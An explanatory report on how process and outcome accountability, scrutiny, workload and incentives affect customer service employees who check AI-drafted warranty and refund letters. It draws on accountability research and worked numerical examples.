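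Professionals also respond to what they know about a reviewer's views. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite two studies of auditors whose results fit what Tetlock would predict. In one, auditors who knew their supervisor's view on whether a company could stay in business were more likely to supply evidence that agreed with it. In the other, auditors who expected a review by someone whose views they didn't know justified their conclusions more thoroughly than those who expected no review.

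In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) found something similar among account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. The study is a useful check on the laboratory findings because its participants had professional experience of answering to clients and colleagues.

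Conformity can also end as soon as the supervisor leaves. Tetlock described to Beck "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move towards the audience's opinion and snap back once the audience has gone. An employee who checks drafts carefully only because one team leader insists on it may stop when that leader moves to another department.

A company cannot keep a reviewer's views secret for long, since employees talk and remember which letters reviewers sent back. It can slow this by rotating reviewers and having them ask open questions. "What in the file supports this refusal, and what counts against it?" reveals less of the reviewer's view than "Why didn't you accept the draft?" The reviewer should also form their own view from the file before seeing what the employee decided. These are inferences from Tetlock's model, and a company would have to test them.

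Employees should know who may review their work and what standards apply, even when they don't know the reviewer's opinion. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* applies Tetlock's condition to teachers who use AI, and argues that people feel less answerable when nobody has specified who checks the tool's output. The employee with the warranty letter should know who may ask about it and what a proper check involves, but not whether that person hopes to see the claim refused.

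### Before the letter goes out and after the complaint

Employees can change their minds more easily if they are questioned while the draft is still on the screen. A company can build this into the software by requiring the employee to write one sentence about the evidence before the "approve" button becomes active. In the 1989 experiment, people thought more openly when they wrote before taking a position, provided they did not know the other person's views. If the software requested the same information after approval, the employee might use the sentence to defend the decision.

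An inquiry after a complaint begins in much worse conditions. The customer is angry, the employee has put their name to the refusal, and the manager probably looks displeased. If the manager asks "Why did you refuse this claim?", the employee may cite the home's power supply even if they had never thought about it before. Tetlock told Beck that holding people accountable for something they cannot undo makes them more extreme and rigid.

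A company still has to investigate complaints, but it can remove some of the pressure on the employee who refused the claim. A second employee can decide the claim afresh, so that the customer's repair does not depend on the first employee admitting a mistake. The company can then ask the first employee what they would need to see in a diagnostic report before refusing a similar claim, which they can answer without first defending the letter.

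### More attention does not guarantee better decisions

Even a well-timed demand for justification may improve an employee's effort more than their decisions. Lerusse tested this with 1,291 local politicians in Belgium, who read positive and negative information about a municipality's primary schools and rated from 0 to 100 how necessary it was to prioritize improving them. Those who had to justify their decision paid more attention to the evidence, but the extra attention did not affect their ratings.

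One reason for this result is that a demand for justification had little bias to correct. Lerusse had expected politicians to be swayed by whichever information came first, but they were not. Her experiment is therefore weaker evidence about tasks in which people do make a predictable mistake, such as trusting a letter because it is fluent.

Lerusse also describes a more worrying experiment by Christensen and Moynihan. Having to justify a decision raised politicians' attention to the evidence by 21%, but it also made them more likely to interpret it in favour of what they already believed. They apparently used some of the additional reading to find support for their position. A log showing that an employee spent four minutes on the diagnostic report would look reassuring whether they were testing the AI draft or collecting reasons to approve it.

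Other research gives similarly modest support for accountability on its own. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit from either process or outcome accountability in experiments on moral judgement. It also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that accountability alone only weakly motivates better performance and that results depend on how complex the task is. Moral judgements differ from warranty decisions, but given these results, it is unwise to expect much from accountability if the employee lacks time, information or skill.

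### Watching employees instead of asking them

Software can constantly record clicks, screen time and letters sent without a manager having to talk to anyone, but this kind of scrutiny has some serious weaknesses under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Employees can tell from the measures what the company wants. If the dashboard counts minutes with the diagnostic report open, an employee can raise the count by opening the report and answering another customer. Tetlock and Mellers describe a related concern about intelligence analysts, who may spend effort convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of working on the question itself.

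Scrutiny may also backfire if employees consider it illegitimate. In a review that Beck quotes, Lerner and Tetlock write that people may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task when they sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence their beliefs. An employee who thinks the software exists to find grounds for dismissal could do only what it requires.

Scrutiny makes many people uncomfortable even in a harmless setting. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants rated their nervousness at an average of 4.30 out of 7, compared with 3.11 for anonymous ones. Yet they also liked the experiment more and had more fun. Being asked for one's opinion can be flattering as well as stressful, and this happens in a conversation but not in a screen recording. Participants with more social anxiety reacted more strongly, thinking in more complex ways before an unknown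 audience and more defensively when they had already committed themselves to a view and expected to face a conservative.

Hall and colleagues cite a study that linked accountability to worse outcomes for employees whose supervisors were already abusive. They also cite research connecting accountability with wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. None of these studies measured the effects of software monitoring on contact-centre staff who use AI, so they identify risks without showing how large those risks are.

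Monitoring also has uses. A log can protect an employee from an unfair accusation by showing that they opened the right document and that the technician's note was missing from it. It can also reveal that a team skips the same step because the software makes the report hard to find. If a manager sees that a new employee often misses evidence in long reports, they can teach the employee how to read one. For these purposes, the company needs to know how employees did the work but doesn't need to rank them.

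The same record could therefore help or harm depending on how the company uses it. Employees have a reason to show where they were unsure if they expect a coach to go through three difficult cases with them, but a reason to hide it if they expect the number of mistakes to affect their pay. Separating the two uses is difficult if the same manager coaches employees and decides on their bonuses. A company could have a colleague without authority over pay do the coaching, and tell employees in advance which records their manager can see.

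If software turns the log into a score or scores conversations automatically, someone still has to read the employee's reply and have the authority to correct the score.

### Playing safe

Accountable employees may protect themselves by choosing whatever is easiest to defend. This could mean rejecting AI drafts, since an employee who rewrites every refusal letter can't be accused of trusting the AI too much. Tetlock and Mellers list indiscriminate aversion to risk and ambiguity among the harmful effects of accountability that researchers have found.

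Most quality reviews would accidentally reward this behaviour because they look for errors that reached a customer. In an invented example, two employees each handle 1,000 drafts, 30 of which contain an error. The first catches 20 of these and needlessly rewrites 50 correct drafts. The second catches 22 and needlessly rewrites 400. If the company counts only false acceptances, the second employee looks slightly better. At ten minutes each, the 350 additional rewrites would take about 58 hours, but a company that does not record false rejections could not notice this extra work.

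Some evidence from accounting fits this concern. Aghazadeh and colleagues report that people in studies of financial reporting generally give less weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, especially when the risk of an inspection is high. In one experiment, auditors who heard second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted the evidence more if it came from an AI system than from a human specialist. An auditor may reasonably expect an inspector to be more forgiving of a mistake by a respected expert.

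Aghazadeh and colleagues got a different result in their own experiment. They asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. The others had to report it on an application for a small business loan, where a lender would examine it. After making a first estimate, participants received a second one, always 6% lower, from either an online valuation algorithm or a human estate agent. They could then revise their own.

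The researchers measured the weight on advice, as Dharanikota and Ilango plan to do. Participants who were deciding whether to sell moved 53% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, while those applying for a loan, who were under more pressure to justify themselves, moved 72%. With a first estimate of $300,000 and advice of $282,000, their final estimates would be about $290,500 and $287,000 respectively.

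Loan applicants who received equally low advice from the human agent moved only 0.58 of the way toward it. A preference for a modest figure, which would be safer to show a lender, may therefore explain part of the result but not all of it. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people value algorithms when they want to appear objective. A further experiment with 101 participants supports this: 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser when the goal was an objective estimate, compared with 37% when the goal was an accurate one. Participants saw humans as more prone to bias and algorithms as more prone to error.

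This suggests a less obvious way scrutiny can backfire in service work. An employee who expects to be accused of favouritism may approve the AI draft because "the system decided" sounds impartial. The pressure to justify the letter about the television would then lead the employee to send it. An employee who expects to be accused of blind trust has an incentive to reject the draft instead. The mistake that accountability encourages probably depends on which criticism employees expect.

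The house experiment supports this only indirectly. Selling a house and applying for a loan differ in more than accountability, and the two groups differed little in how much they worried about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had not predicted that loan applicants would rely on the advice more. They did not compare the estimates with a true value, so we can't judge whether greater reliance was right or wrong. They also did not measure false rejections or false acceptances, which matter for warranty letters.

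Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price. Among those deciding whether to sell, this raised reliance on the algorithm from 0.53 to 0.65. Loan applicants relied on the algorithm about equally with the figure (0.70) and without it (0.72), although the figure strongly increased their reliance on the human agent. A company should therefore be careful about advertising its AI tool's accuracy to employees who feel little accountability. The figure may encourage them to rely on the tool without helping them identify which drafts are inaccurate.

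To avoid pushing employees toward either accepting or rejecting drafts, a reviewer can ask what evidence supported the decision in both cases. The review has to include some drafts that employees rewrote, and a needless rewrite has to count as a mistake, though usually a less serious one than a wrong refusal. Employees also need a third option besides approving and rejecting, such as asking the technician when the technician's note is unclear.

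### Reasons to hide AI use

Because monitoring accountability applies only to work that involves an AI tool, it also gives employees a reason to hide that they used one. An employee who has to justify every AI-assisted letter, but none they wrote themselves, can avoid doing so by not mentioning the tool. They might paste the claim into a chatbot on their phone, copy the result and send it as their own work. The AI draft would then go unchecked and unrecorded, and the customer's details would have left the company's systems.

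Tetlock's model implies that such concealment is more likely when employees know their supervisor disapproves of AI, because hiding the tool is an easy way to appear to agree. Employees whose supervisor wants high AI use have a reason to exaggerate their use of it, and may record a draft as accepted after rewriting most of it. In both cases, the company loses information it needs to find out how often the tool is wrong.

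A company can reduce these incentives by asking for evidence in every refusal, whether a person or the tool drafted it, and by adding a short question about the tool only when the log already shows its use. It should also avoid making disclosure riskier for employees than silence. An employee who reports nearly sending a wrong letter gives the company a useful example of the tool's weaknesses. If that employee gets a warning, colleagues have good reason not to report their own near misses.

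## Should employees answer for results or for following the procedure?

Employees who approve AI drafts should probably answer mainly for whether the evidence in the file supported their decision. A completed checklist does not show whether it did, and complaints come too rarely and too late to show how carefully one person checks. Le and Kunz instead advise managers to hold employees accountable for the outcomes of their decisions, largely because of Study 5, the last of their six experiments.

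### The warranty experiment

The television claim comes from Study 5, in which about 240 online participants played customer service representatives and decided whether to use the AI tool's refusal letter.

As in the other experiments, participants read either strict or lax instructions about checking the tool's work. Le and Kunz also told them how the company would evaluate their performance. In the process condition, this depended on whether they followed the company's procedures for reviewing warranty claims, regardless of the outcome. In the outcome condition, it depended on the results of the decision, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests.

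Le and Kunz found that participants felt more accountable for whichever their condition emphasized, the process or the outcome, but still felt some accountability for both. Those in the process condition rated their accountability at 6.08 out of 7 for the process and 5.28 for the outcome. Those in the outcome condition rated theirs at 5.93 for the outcome and 4.13 for the process.

Le and Kunz expected outcome accountability to keep complacent people alert, because they would have to defend the result. They thought process accountability might instead create an "illusion of due diligence", in which people mistake following the steps for evaluating the letter. To test this, they scored participants' inclination to make commission errors rather than counting approved letters.

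In the process condition, each additional point of complacency was associated with a 0.43-point higher error score. In the outcome condition, complacency had no clear association with errors (−0.09 points, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.21). The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

Le and Kunz's explanation is plausible. An employee who expects a manager to review the boxes on a claim form can skim the diagnostic report and still pass the review. Skimming is riskier if the manager will ask whether the customer should have received a repair.

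### What the result leaves open

Study 5 shows that the type of accountability changed the link between complacency and errors, but not that outcome accountability reduced errors. The link would weaken whether complacent participants became more careful or careful participants became less accurate.

A participant of average complacency was slightly more inclined to trust the wrong letter under outcome accountability (the coefficient comparing the two conditions was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.26). Chance could easily explain this difference, since the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.7.

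Le and Kunz's equations also allow a rough estimate for participants who were more or less complacent than average:

difference in error score (outcome − process) = 0.20 − 0.53 × (complacency − average complacency)

Participants' complacency scores typically differed from the average by about 1.2 points. Outcome accountability would lower the error score by about 0.45 for a participant that far above the average and raise it by about 0.85 for one that far below. Le and Kunz do not report these comparisons, and the estimates are too uncertain to establish that outcome accountability leads careful employees to make more errors. But a manager who introduces it for a whole department cannot count on fewer errors overall.

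There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The full model explained only about 5% of the variation in the error score. When Le and Kunz analyzed the two conditions together, complacency did not significantly predict errors, with coefficients of 0.20 and 0.16 depending on what else the model included. Feeling accountable for checking had no clear direct link to errors either.

Some of the difference may come from the wording. "Regardless of the outcome" could suggest to participants that nobody minded whether the refusal was right, and few companies would put that phrase in a handbook. The outcome instruction named two results that can conflict, since an expensive repair satisfies the customer but costs the company money. An employee could therefore refuse the television claim and believe they were serving the company's interests.

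The quality of the procedure matters too. A good one might require employees to compare every reason in a refusal letter with the technician's findings. Anyone who followed that step properly would notice the line about the power unit. Study 5 did not compare good and bad procedures, so it cannot show that process accountability fails when the procedure includes the right check. It also has the same limits as the other five experiments, such as a fictional employer and no real consequences.

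Le and Kunz's example of outcome accountability shows how easily it can be confused with process accountability. They cite the AI compliance programme of the consulting firm Accenture, which they say sets company-wide policies and performance expectations. But an employee who answers for following a policy has process accountability, even if the policy aims at good outcomes.

### The older case for process accountability

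Psychologists have more often recommended process accountability. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) studied why people keep putting money into a failing project and compared several ways to make them respond to the evidence. Two of the three most effective were evaluating people on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out, and making a bad outcome less threatening.

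The two remedies probably work for the same reason. Someone whose reputation depends on the outcome has a motive to insist that their first choice was right. Suppose the customer replies to the refusal with an electrician's letter confirming that the home's power supply is fine. For an employee who answers for outcomes, accepting the letter means admitting a bad outcome, which they can avoid by questioning the electrician. If the employee answers for process instead, they can say that the refusal was reasonable on the first evidence and that the new evidence changes the decision.

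Le and Kunz count the need to defend past decisions as an advantage of outcome accountability, which seems odd because in Tetlock's model that need produces defensive bolstering. They may still be right about the time before an employee approves a draft, when expecting to defend the result can encourage the employee to check the draft more closely.

Outcome accountability also gives people little idea of how to improve. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) quotes the comparison and lists several experiments in which outcome accountability appeared to harm judgement. One is Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's, in which participants judged other people's attitudes and outcome accountability appeared to make them think in less complex ways.

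The advantage of process accountability depends on the task, however. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability consistently produced better judgements than outcome accountability in simpler tasks, where each clue counted separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. The researchers attribute this to the kind of thinking that process accountability improves, which is analysing how much each clue matters.

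Warranty claims can involve both kinds of task. The purchase date and the serial number count separately, and an employee can check them one by one. But the irregular power reading suggests a problem in the customer's home when considered alone, while together with the technician's note it may point to a defect in the set. An employee who considers each item separately could therefore follow a sensible method and still refuse the claim.

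Several newer experiments have cast doubt on the older findings. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a record of replication attempts, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment and classes it as failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability instructions and again did not find them.

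An earlier researcher had reported that accountability reduces people's irrational tendency to avoid losses. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. Neither had any effect in the first two experiments. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) likewise found that having to justify how they made a judgement changed neither people's accuracy nor their strategy.

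These results make it hard to defend a general rule that process accountability is better, but they do not show that it is useless. The experiments on losses and failing projects tested whether it corrects particular biases, whereas the employee with the television claim mainly has to notice a line of text.

*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation from Rotterdam, treats the choice between accountability for results and accountability for procedure as an open question that may depend on the situation. Its separate experiments cover learning from several clues, puzzles that require insight, adapting one's decisions, and loan officers. One experiment uses both compensatory environments, where good points can make up for bad ones, and noncompensatory environments, where one clue can outweigh all the others. The television claim is closer to the noncompensatory kind, because correct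 paperwork doesn't make up for ignoring the possible defect.

### Ten months of forecasts

Most of the older experiments lasted a single session, so participants could not learn from their results. Chang and colleagues had 1,850 people forecast world events from August 2014 to June 2015. There were 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants could revise their forecasts until the answer was known.

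Everyone in the main experiment first took a 90-minute online forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to one of three types of accountability. The outcome group answered only for accuracy and could reach its forecasts however it liked. The process group answered for the quality of its forecasting process. A hybrid group answered equally for both.

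Half of the process score measured activity, including how often participants updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing the forecast.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question where the forecaster gave probability p to the answer that turned out to be right, the formula is:

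Brier score = (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))²

A forecaster who gave the right answer a 75% chance would score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 2. The table shows each group's score after Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within it, and how often the explanations persuaded other forecasters.

| | Outcome | Hybrid | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
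| What participants answered for | Accuracy | Accuracy and method, equally | Method |
| Brier score of the averaged forecasts (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.330 |
| Share of readings after which the reader changed their own forecast | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, by a small margin. On a yes-or-no question, its score corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 63%, compared with 59% for the process group. When Chang and colleagues analysed individuals instead of averaged forecasts, the difference was smaller, and it disappeared under one of their two measures of accuracy. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

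Individuals in the outcome and process groups were similarly accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. This fits the idea that people who answer for outcomes try different approaches and keep the ones that work.

In all three groups, participants who reported using the course's guidelines more often made better forecasts, so the course itself does not seem to have been the problem. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, was the least accurate. Chang and colleagues suspected beforehand that people who answer for their process might become self-conscious about their thinking and explore less. Evaluating employees on how they follow a procedure can therefore produce disappointing results even when the procedure is good.

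Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading an explanation from the process group. Across the three groups, 85% of these changes improved the forecast, and the size of the improvement did not depend on which group wrote the explanation. In a claims department, employees who have to write down their reasons may leave better notes for whoever takes over the case.

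The frequency of feedback may explain part of the difference between the groups, because the outcome group received an accuracy score about three times a month, while the process group received its process score monthly. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that they could test only one version of each type, and that a critic can always call a losing version unfairly weak.

They also report a much larger gap between outcome accountability and no accountability, with Brier scores of 0.282 and 0.411 in a separate comparison. The gap is hard to interpret because, as Chang and colleagues say, the participants were not well matched, and those without accountability received neither training nor feedback. The training probably mattered little, since an untrained group held accountable for outcomes did about as well as a trained one.

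### Two meanings of "process"

The results may conflict because "process" can mean different things. Chang and colleagues describe a range from tight versions, which prescribe every step, to loose ones, in which people only know that someone will examine their reasons. Study 5 used a tight version, whereas laboratory research on biases has mostly used loose ones. Chang and colleagues aimed for the middle by teaching guidelines but letting people decide when to apply them.

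This explains some of the conflict. We can learn little from Study 5 about employees who have to explain why the evidence supports a refusal, because nobody's performance evaluation in the process condition depended on giving such an explanation.

But the definitions can't explain all of the results. Chang and colleagues' process group had to give reasons, and other trained forecasters rated them, yet the outcome group still did better. The failed replications also had people justify how they made their decisions rather than tick boxes. Asking employees for reasons is more promising than asking them to tick boxes, but it won't necessarily work better than holding them accountable for outcomes.

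A direct test would add a third condition to Study 5. Some participants would answer for following the procedure, some would answer for the result, and some would have to explain what in the diagnostic report supported their decision. The researchers would then count how many wrong letters each group approved and how many correct ones it rejected.

### Errors that a document can reveal

Employees can often check an AI draft against a document before anyone acts on it. The line about the power unit is in the diagnostic report from the beginning, whereas a forecaster in 2014 could not look up what North Korea would do the following spring. Outcome accountability might therefore work in Study 5 simply because participants who wanted the right result could get it by reading.

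This difference doesn't explain why the findings conflict, since outcome accountability also did better in the forecasting experiment. But it gives a company a reason to improve its procedure. If comparing a letter with the report would reveal a certain kind of error, the company can require that comparison. Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability may work best where standard practice reliably leads to good results. Many warranty checks fit that description.

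They also point out that the more precisely a company can describe a process, the easier it is to automate. Software could check the purchase date against the warranty period and stop a letter if the two conflict. Employees would then deal mostly with cases that the procedure does not cover, such as a technician's vague remark. In these cases, having followed the steps is a weaker defence than being able to explain the evidence.

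### Waiting for complaints

People can learn from outcomes only if they find out what happened and the outcome is a reliable sign of how good the decision was. Forecasters had both advantages, because every question eventually had a clear answer and new answers arrived throughout the ten months. That is a good explanation for why outcome accountability did better there than in experiments that ended after one session. In Study 5, however, participants handled one letter and never learned what happened to the customer, so any benefit of outcome accountability must have come from anticipating the result.

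Customer service employees see many outcomes, but few of them show whether a particular letter was right. For example, two employees might each handle 500 AI-drafted letters a month, of which an average of 10 contain an error. The first employee misses an average of 4 errors a month and the second misses 1. If a quarter of the missed errors lead to a complaint, the first employee would get an average of one complaint a month and the second would get one every four months.

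If complaints arrive independently of each other, the chance of a month without any is e^(−m), where m is the average number of complaints per month and e is about 2.718. The first employee, who misses four times as many errors as the second, still has an e^(−1), or about 37%, chance of a month without complaints. The second employee's chance is e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

A manager who compares the two employees' complaints after one month will often draw the wrong conclusion. The less careful employee will have more complaints in only about 55% of months. They will tie in 36%, and the more careful employee will have more in 9%. A monthly bonus for the fewest complaints would reward luck about as often as it rewards checking.

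After a year, the less careful employee would have more complaints about 99% of the time, but by then would have let through 48 errors on average. Most colleagues also differ by less than these two do. If one employee misses an average of 3 errors a month and another misses 2, ranking them by a full year of complaints would be correct only about three times in four.

Real complaints are even less informative than in this example, because customers also complain about correct refusals and have no reason to complain when they receive a free repair by mistake. Employees who answer for complaints can protect themselves by approving doubtful claims, even when the AI correctly drafts a refusal. The company would then have higher repair costs but fewer complaints, and might conclude from the drop in complaints that its employees were checking better.

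People can manipulate outcome measures in less obvious ways too. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying for services in advance, which hurt the company as a whole. Tetlock and Mellers imagine intelligence analysts similarly choosing questions whose answers are easy to predict. A claims employee could choose simple claims and leave the long diagnostic reports to others.

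Tetlock and Mellers also warn of the opposite danger, that process accountability can become a ritual that protects people from awkward questions, while reviewers who think alike overlook the same mistakes. Judging employees by outcomes can then help someone who disagrees with everyone else. If a department routinely blames home wiring for faults, an employee who keeps approving repairs may look careless to colleagues until later inspections show that the sets were defective.

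In the example, three out of four missed errors bring no complaint, so an employee who answers only for complaints can count them as successes. Markman and Tetlock, in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, found that people who answered for their decision process distinguished more sharply between a clear win and a near loss than people who answered only for outcomes. This suggests that process accountability could help employees take a missed error seriously even when no customer complains, provided that someone finds the error and tells them about it. Audits can find errors that customers never report.

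### Combining the two

Most companies will end up holding employees accountable for both results and procedure. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that most accountability systems are hybrids of the two that change over time. The forecasting experiment gives some reason to welcome this. Its hybrid group was more accurate than the process group when Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts, and its explanations persuaded readers more often than the outcome group's.

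A contact centre should not simply copy the equal weights that Chang and colleagues used, because they say the balance should depend on the task, the people and how reliably a good process leads to good outcomes. Their forecasters got a clear answer to every question they forecast, whereas a claims employee may hear nothing about most letters. This is a reason to give monthly complaints about one employee very little weight and the quality of that employee's explanations much more.

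Outcomes are more useful for judging whether the arrangement as a whole works. If a department's 40 employees each miss an average of 2.5 errors a month, and a quarter of those errors lead to a complaint, the department would receive about 25 complaints a month. If a new step in the procedure halved the number of missed errors, complaints would fall to 12 or 13, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Complaints can therefore show whether the procedure needs to change, even though they are almost useless for judging one employee's month.

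In individual cases, the reviewer can look at the employee's explanation before the outcome. If the diagnostic report was wrong, a well-reasoned refusal may deserve no criticism, though the customer still needs a repair. The reviewer should also be willing to criticise a correct refusal if the employee can't say what supported it, because the same habit will eventually lead to a wrong one.

Hybrid accountability also gives employees goals that can conflict. Chang and colleagues cite research on team rewards in which people with conflicting goals concentrated on one and ignored the other. An employee who must write careful explanations but receives a bonus for few complaints will soon learn that avoiding complaints matters more. The company can avoid this by leaving individual complaint counts out of the bonus while still investigating each complaint and correcting the decision when the customer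 is right.

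## What happens when the work is complex and time is short?

Employees probably check less when they are busy. Accountability may influence which checks they drop, but it does not give them more time. In Study 3, Le and Kunz found a clear link between low accountability and complacency only when a task was complex and participants had a lot of other work. They did not test whether accountability helps employees who have no time to read the file.

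### Complex work and heavy work

Le and Kunz define task complexity as how mentally demanding people find a task with many steps and pieces of information. Task load is how demanding the work feels under the conditions in which people do it. A heavy load forces people to divide their attention among several tasks.

A task's complexity is different from how heavy the work feels. Correcting an address is simple but can feel like heavy work when 30 customers are waiting, while a refund for four items bought with two vouchers is complex even when nobody else is waiting. Someone who has handled hundreds of voucher refunds may find the next one easy, though it has just as many steps. Clearer documents and training help with complexity, but a heavy load usually calls for fewer cases or more staff.

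### The missing charger

In Study 3, 279 online participants played customer service representatives at a fictional electronics shop. A customer who wanted a refund had mentioned that the charger was missing, but the AI tool's report on the request left this out. Participants reviewed the report before it went to the finance department.

As in the other experiments, participants read either strict or lax instructions about checking. Some then read a detailed five-step refund procedure, and others read a simplified version. Some also read that they had several urgent tasks, and others that they had only a few requests and no pressing deadlines. The table shows how strongly low accountability was linked to complacency in each situation.

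| Task complexity | Task load | Extra complacency for each point of lower accountability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| Low | High | 0.001 | −0.22 to 0.23 |
| High | Low | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.33 |
| High | High | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.59 |

The link is clear only in the last row. The lax instructions lowered felt accountability by about 0.9 points on average. If the link is causal, a drop of that size would raise complacency by about 0.3 points when complexity and load are both high, which is roughly a quarter of the typical spread between participants.

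The evidence that the combination of heavy load and complexity matters is fairly weak. Its coefficient was 0.12 with a standard error of 0.06, which is barely statistically significant, and the confidence intervals in the table overlap. Neither a heavy load nor complexity strengthened the link on its own. One possible reason is that even a busy person can check a simple refund quickly.

The "high" and "low" complexity results also appear to reflect how complex participants found the task rather than which version of the procedure they read. Le and Kunz's coefficients match the table if "high" means a typical amount above the average complexity rating and "low" means the same amount below it. The detailed procedure raised that rating only from 3.61 to 4.14. People who find the same refund harder may also be less experienced or less patient, and random assignment does not rule out those differences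 as an explanation.

Le and Kunz asked participants to accept or reject the report but give no results for this decision, so we don't know how many people missed the charger or whether the strict instructions helped anyone notice it. They do report that more complacent participants were less willing to oversee AI output.

### Does accountability help, or does its absence hurt?

Two explanations could account for the stronger link between accountability and complacency under pressure. Accountability may matter most then because it keeps busy employees from skipping the check. Or employees who feel unaccountable may stop checking under pressure, while accountable employees carry on as before. Only under the first explanation would accountable employees become more careful as the pressure rises.

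Le and Kunz's equations allow a rough comparison among participants who found the task complex. The heavy load raised complacency by about 0.4 points for those who felt less accountable than average by a typical amount, and lowered it by about 0.2 points for those who felt more accountable by the same amount. Both readings may be partly right, but the margin of error is too wide to tell.

Neither reading shows that accountability works when there is no time to check. The urgent tasks in Study 3 existed only in the scenario, so participants could always compare the report with the customer's request without delaying other work. An accountable employee in a contact centre has to take that time from something else. To test accountability under time pressure, researchers would have to give participants real competing tasks and a deadline, then count the errors they let through.

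### How many checks fit into a shift

Suppose an employee handles 70 cases in a 420-minute shift. Each case needs 5 minutes of work besides checking the AI draft, such as talking to the customer and updating the account. That work takes 350 minutes, which leaves 70 minutes for checking. If a proper check takes 2 minutes, checking every draft would take 140 minutes, so the employee has time to check only 35 of the 70.

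The general formula is:

share of drafts checked = (shift length − cases × other work per case) ÷ (cases × time per check)

Small changes in the number of cases make a large difference, because checking gets only the time that everything else leaves over.

| Cases in the shift | Minutes left for checking | Drafts the employee can check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 60 | 100% |
| 70 | 70 | 35 | 50% |
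| 80 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 84 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At 70 cases, an employee could also give every draft one minute. Whether that is better depends on what the employee can find in half the time a full check takes. A minute might be enough to compare a refund amount with the receipt, but not to find one line in a long diagnostic report.

The problem is worse when some cases are complex. Suppose 60 of the 70 drafts take 1 minute each to check and the other 10 take 8. The total is still 140 minutes, and the employee still has only 70. If they check all the simple drafts and one complex one, they will have checked 61 of the 70. A manager would see that the employee had checked 87% of the drafts, although nine of the ten complex ones went out unread. A company that counts checks should therefore count them separately for simple and complex cases.

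An AI tool can save enough time for employees to check its output. If drafts cut the other work on each case from 5 minutes to 4, the employee in the original example would have 140 minutes left and could check all 70 drafts. But if the company then raises the caseload to 84, the employee can again check only half. Managers often plan to use the saved time for extra cases, so they cannot also count on it for oversight.

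Le and Kunz advise companies to remove unnecessary steps so that employees have more attention for checking. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it, and it works only if the number of cases stays the same.

### What a speed target rewards

Contact centres commonly measure average handling time, the average time an employee spends on each contact, including the paperwork afterwards. In the example, an employee who handles 70 cases in 420 minutes averages 6 minutes per case. Checking every draft would raise the average to 7 minutes. If the target is 6, the employee can meet it only by skipping checks.

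Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, some of them hard to measure. In such a job, pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. If a factory pays by the piece and can't easily measure quality, workers may produce more pieces of lower quality. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores similarly argue that teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests leave out.

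A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose an employee gives s minutes of attention to speed and c minutes to checking. Each minute on speed earns a reward of w, and each minute on checking earns v. The effort costs the employee C, which depends only on the total number of minutes:

benefit to the employee = w × s + v × c − C(s + c)

If an employee moves one minute of effort from checking to speed, total effort stays the same and the benefit changes by w − v. The employee therefore gains by checking less whenever speed brings more benefit than checking. If nobody ever asks about the checks, v is zero and the model predicts no checking.

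Real employees are usually better than that, because many care whether the customer gets the right refund. A place near the top of a weekly ranking, or a quiet conversation with a supervisor about slow calls, can have the same effect as money if it matters to the employee.

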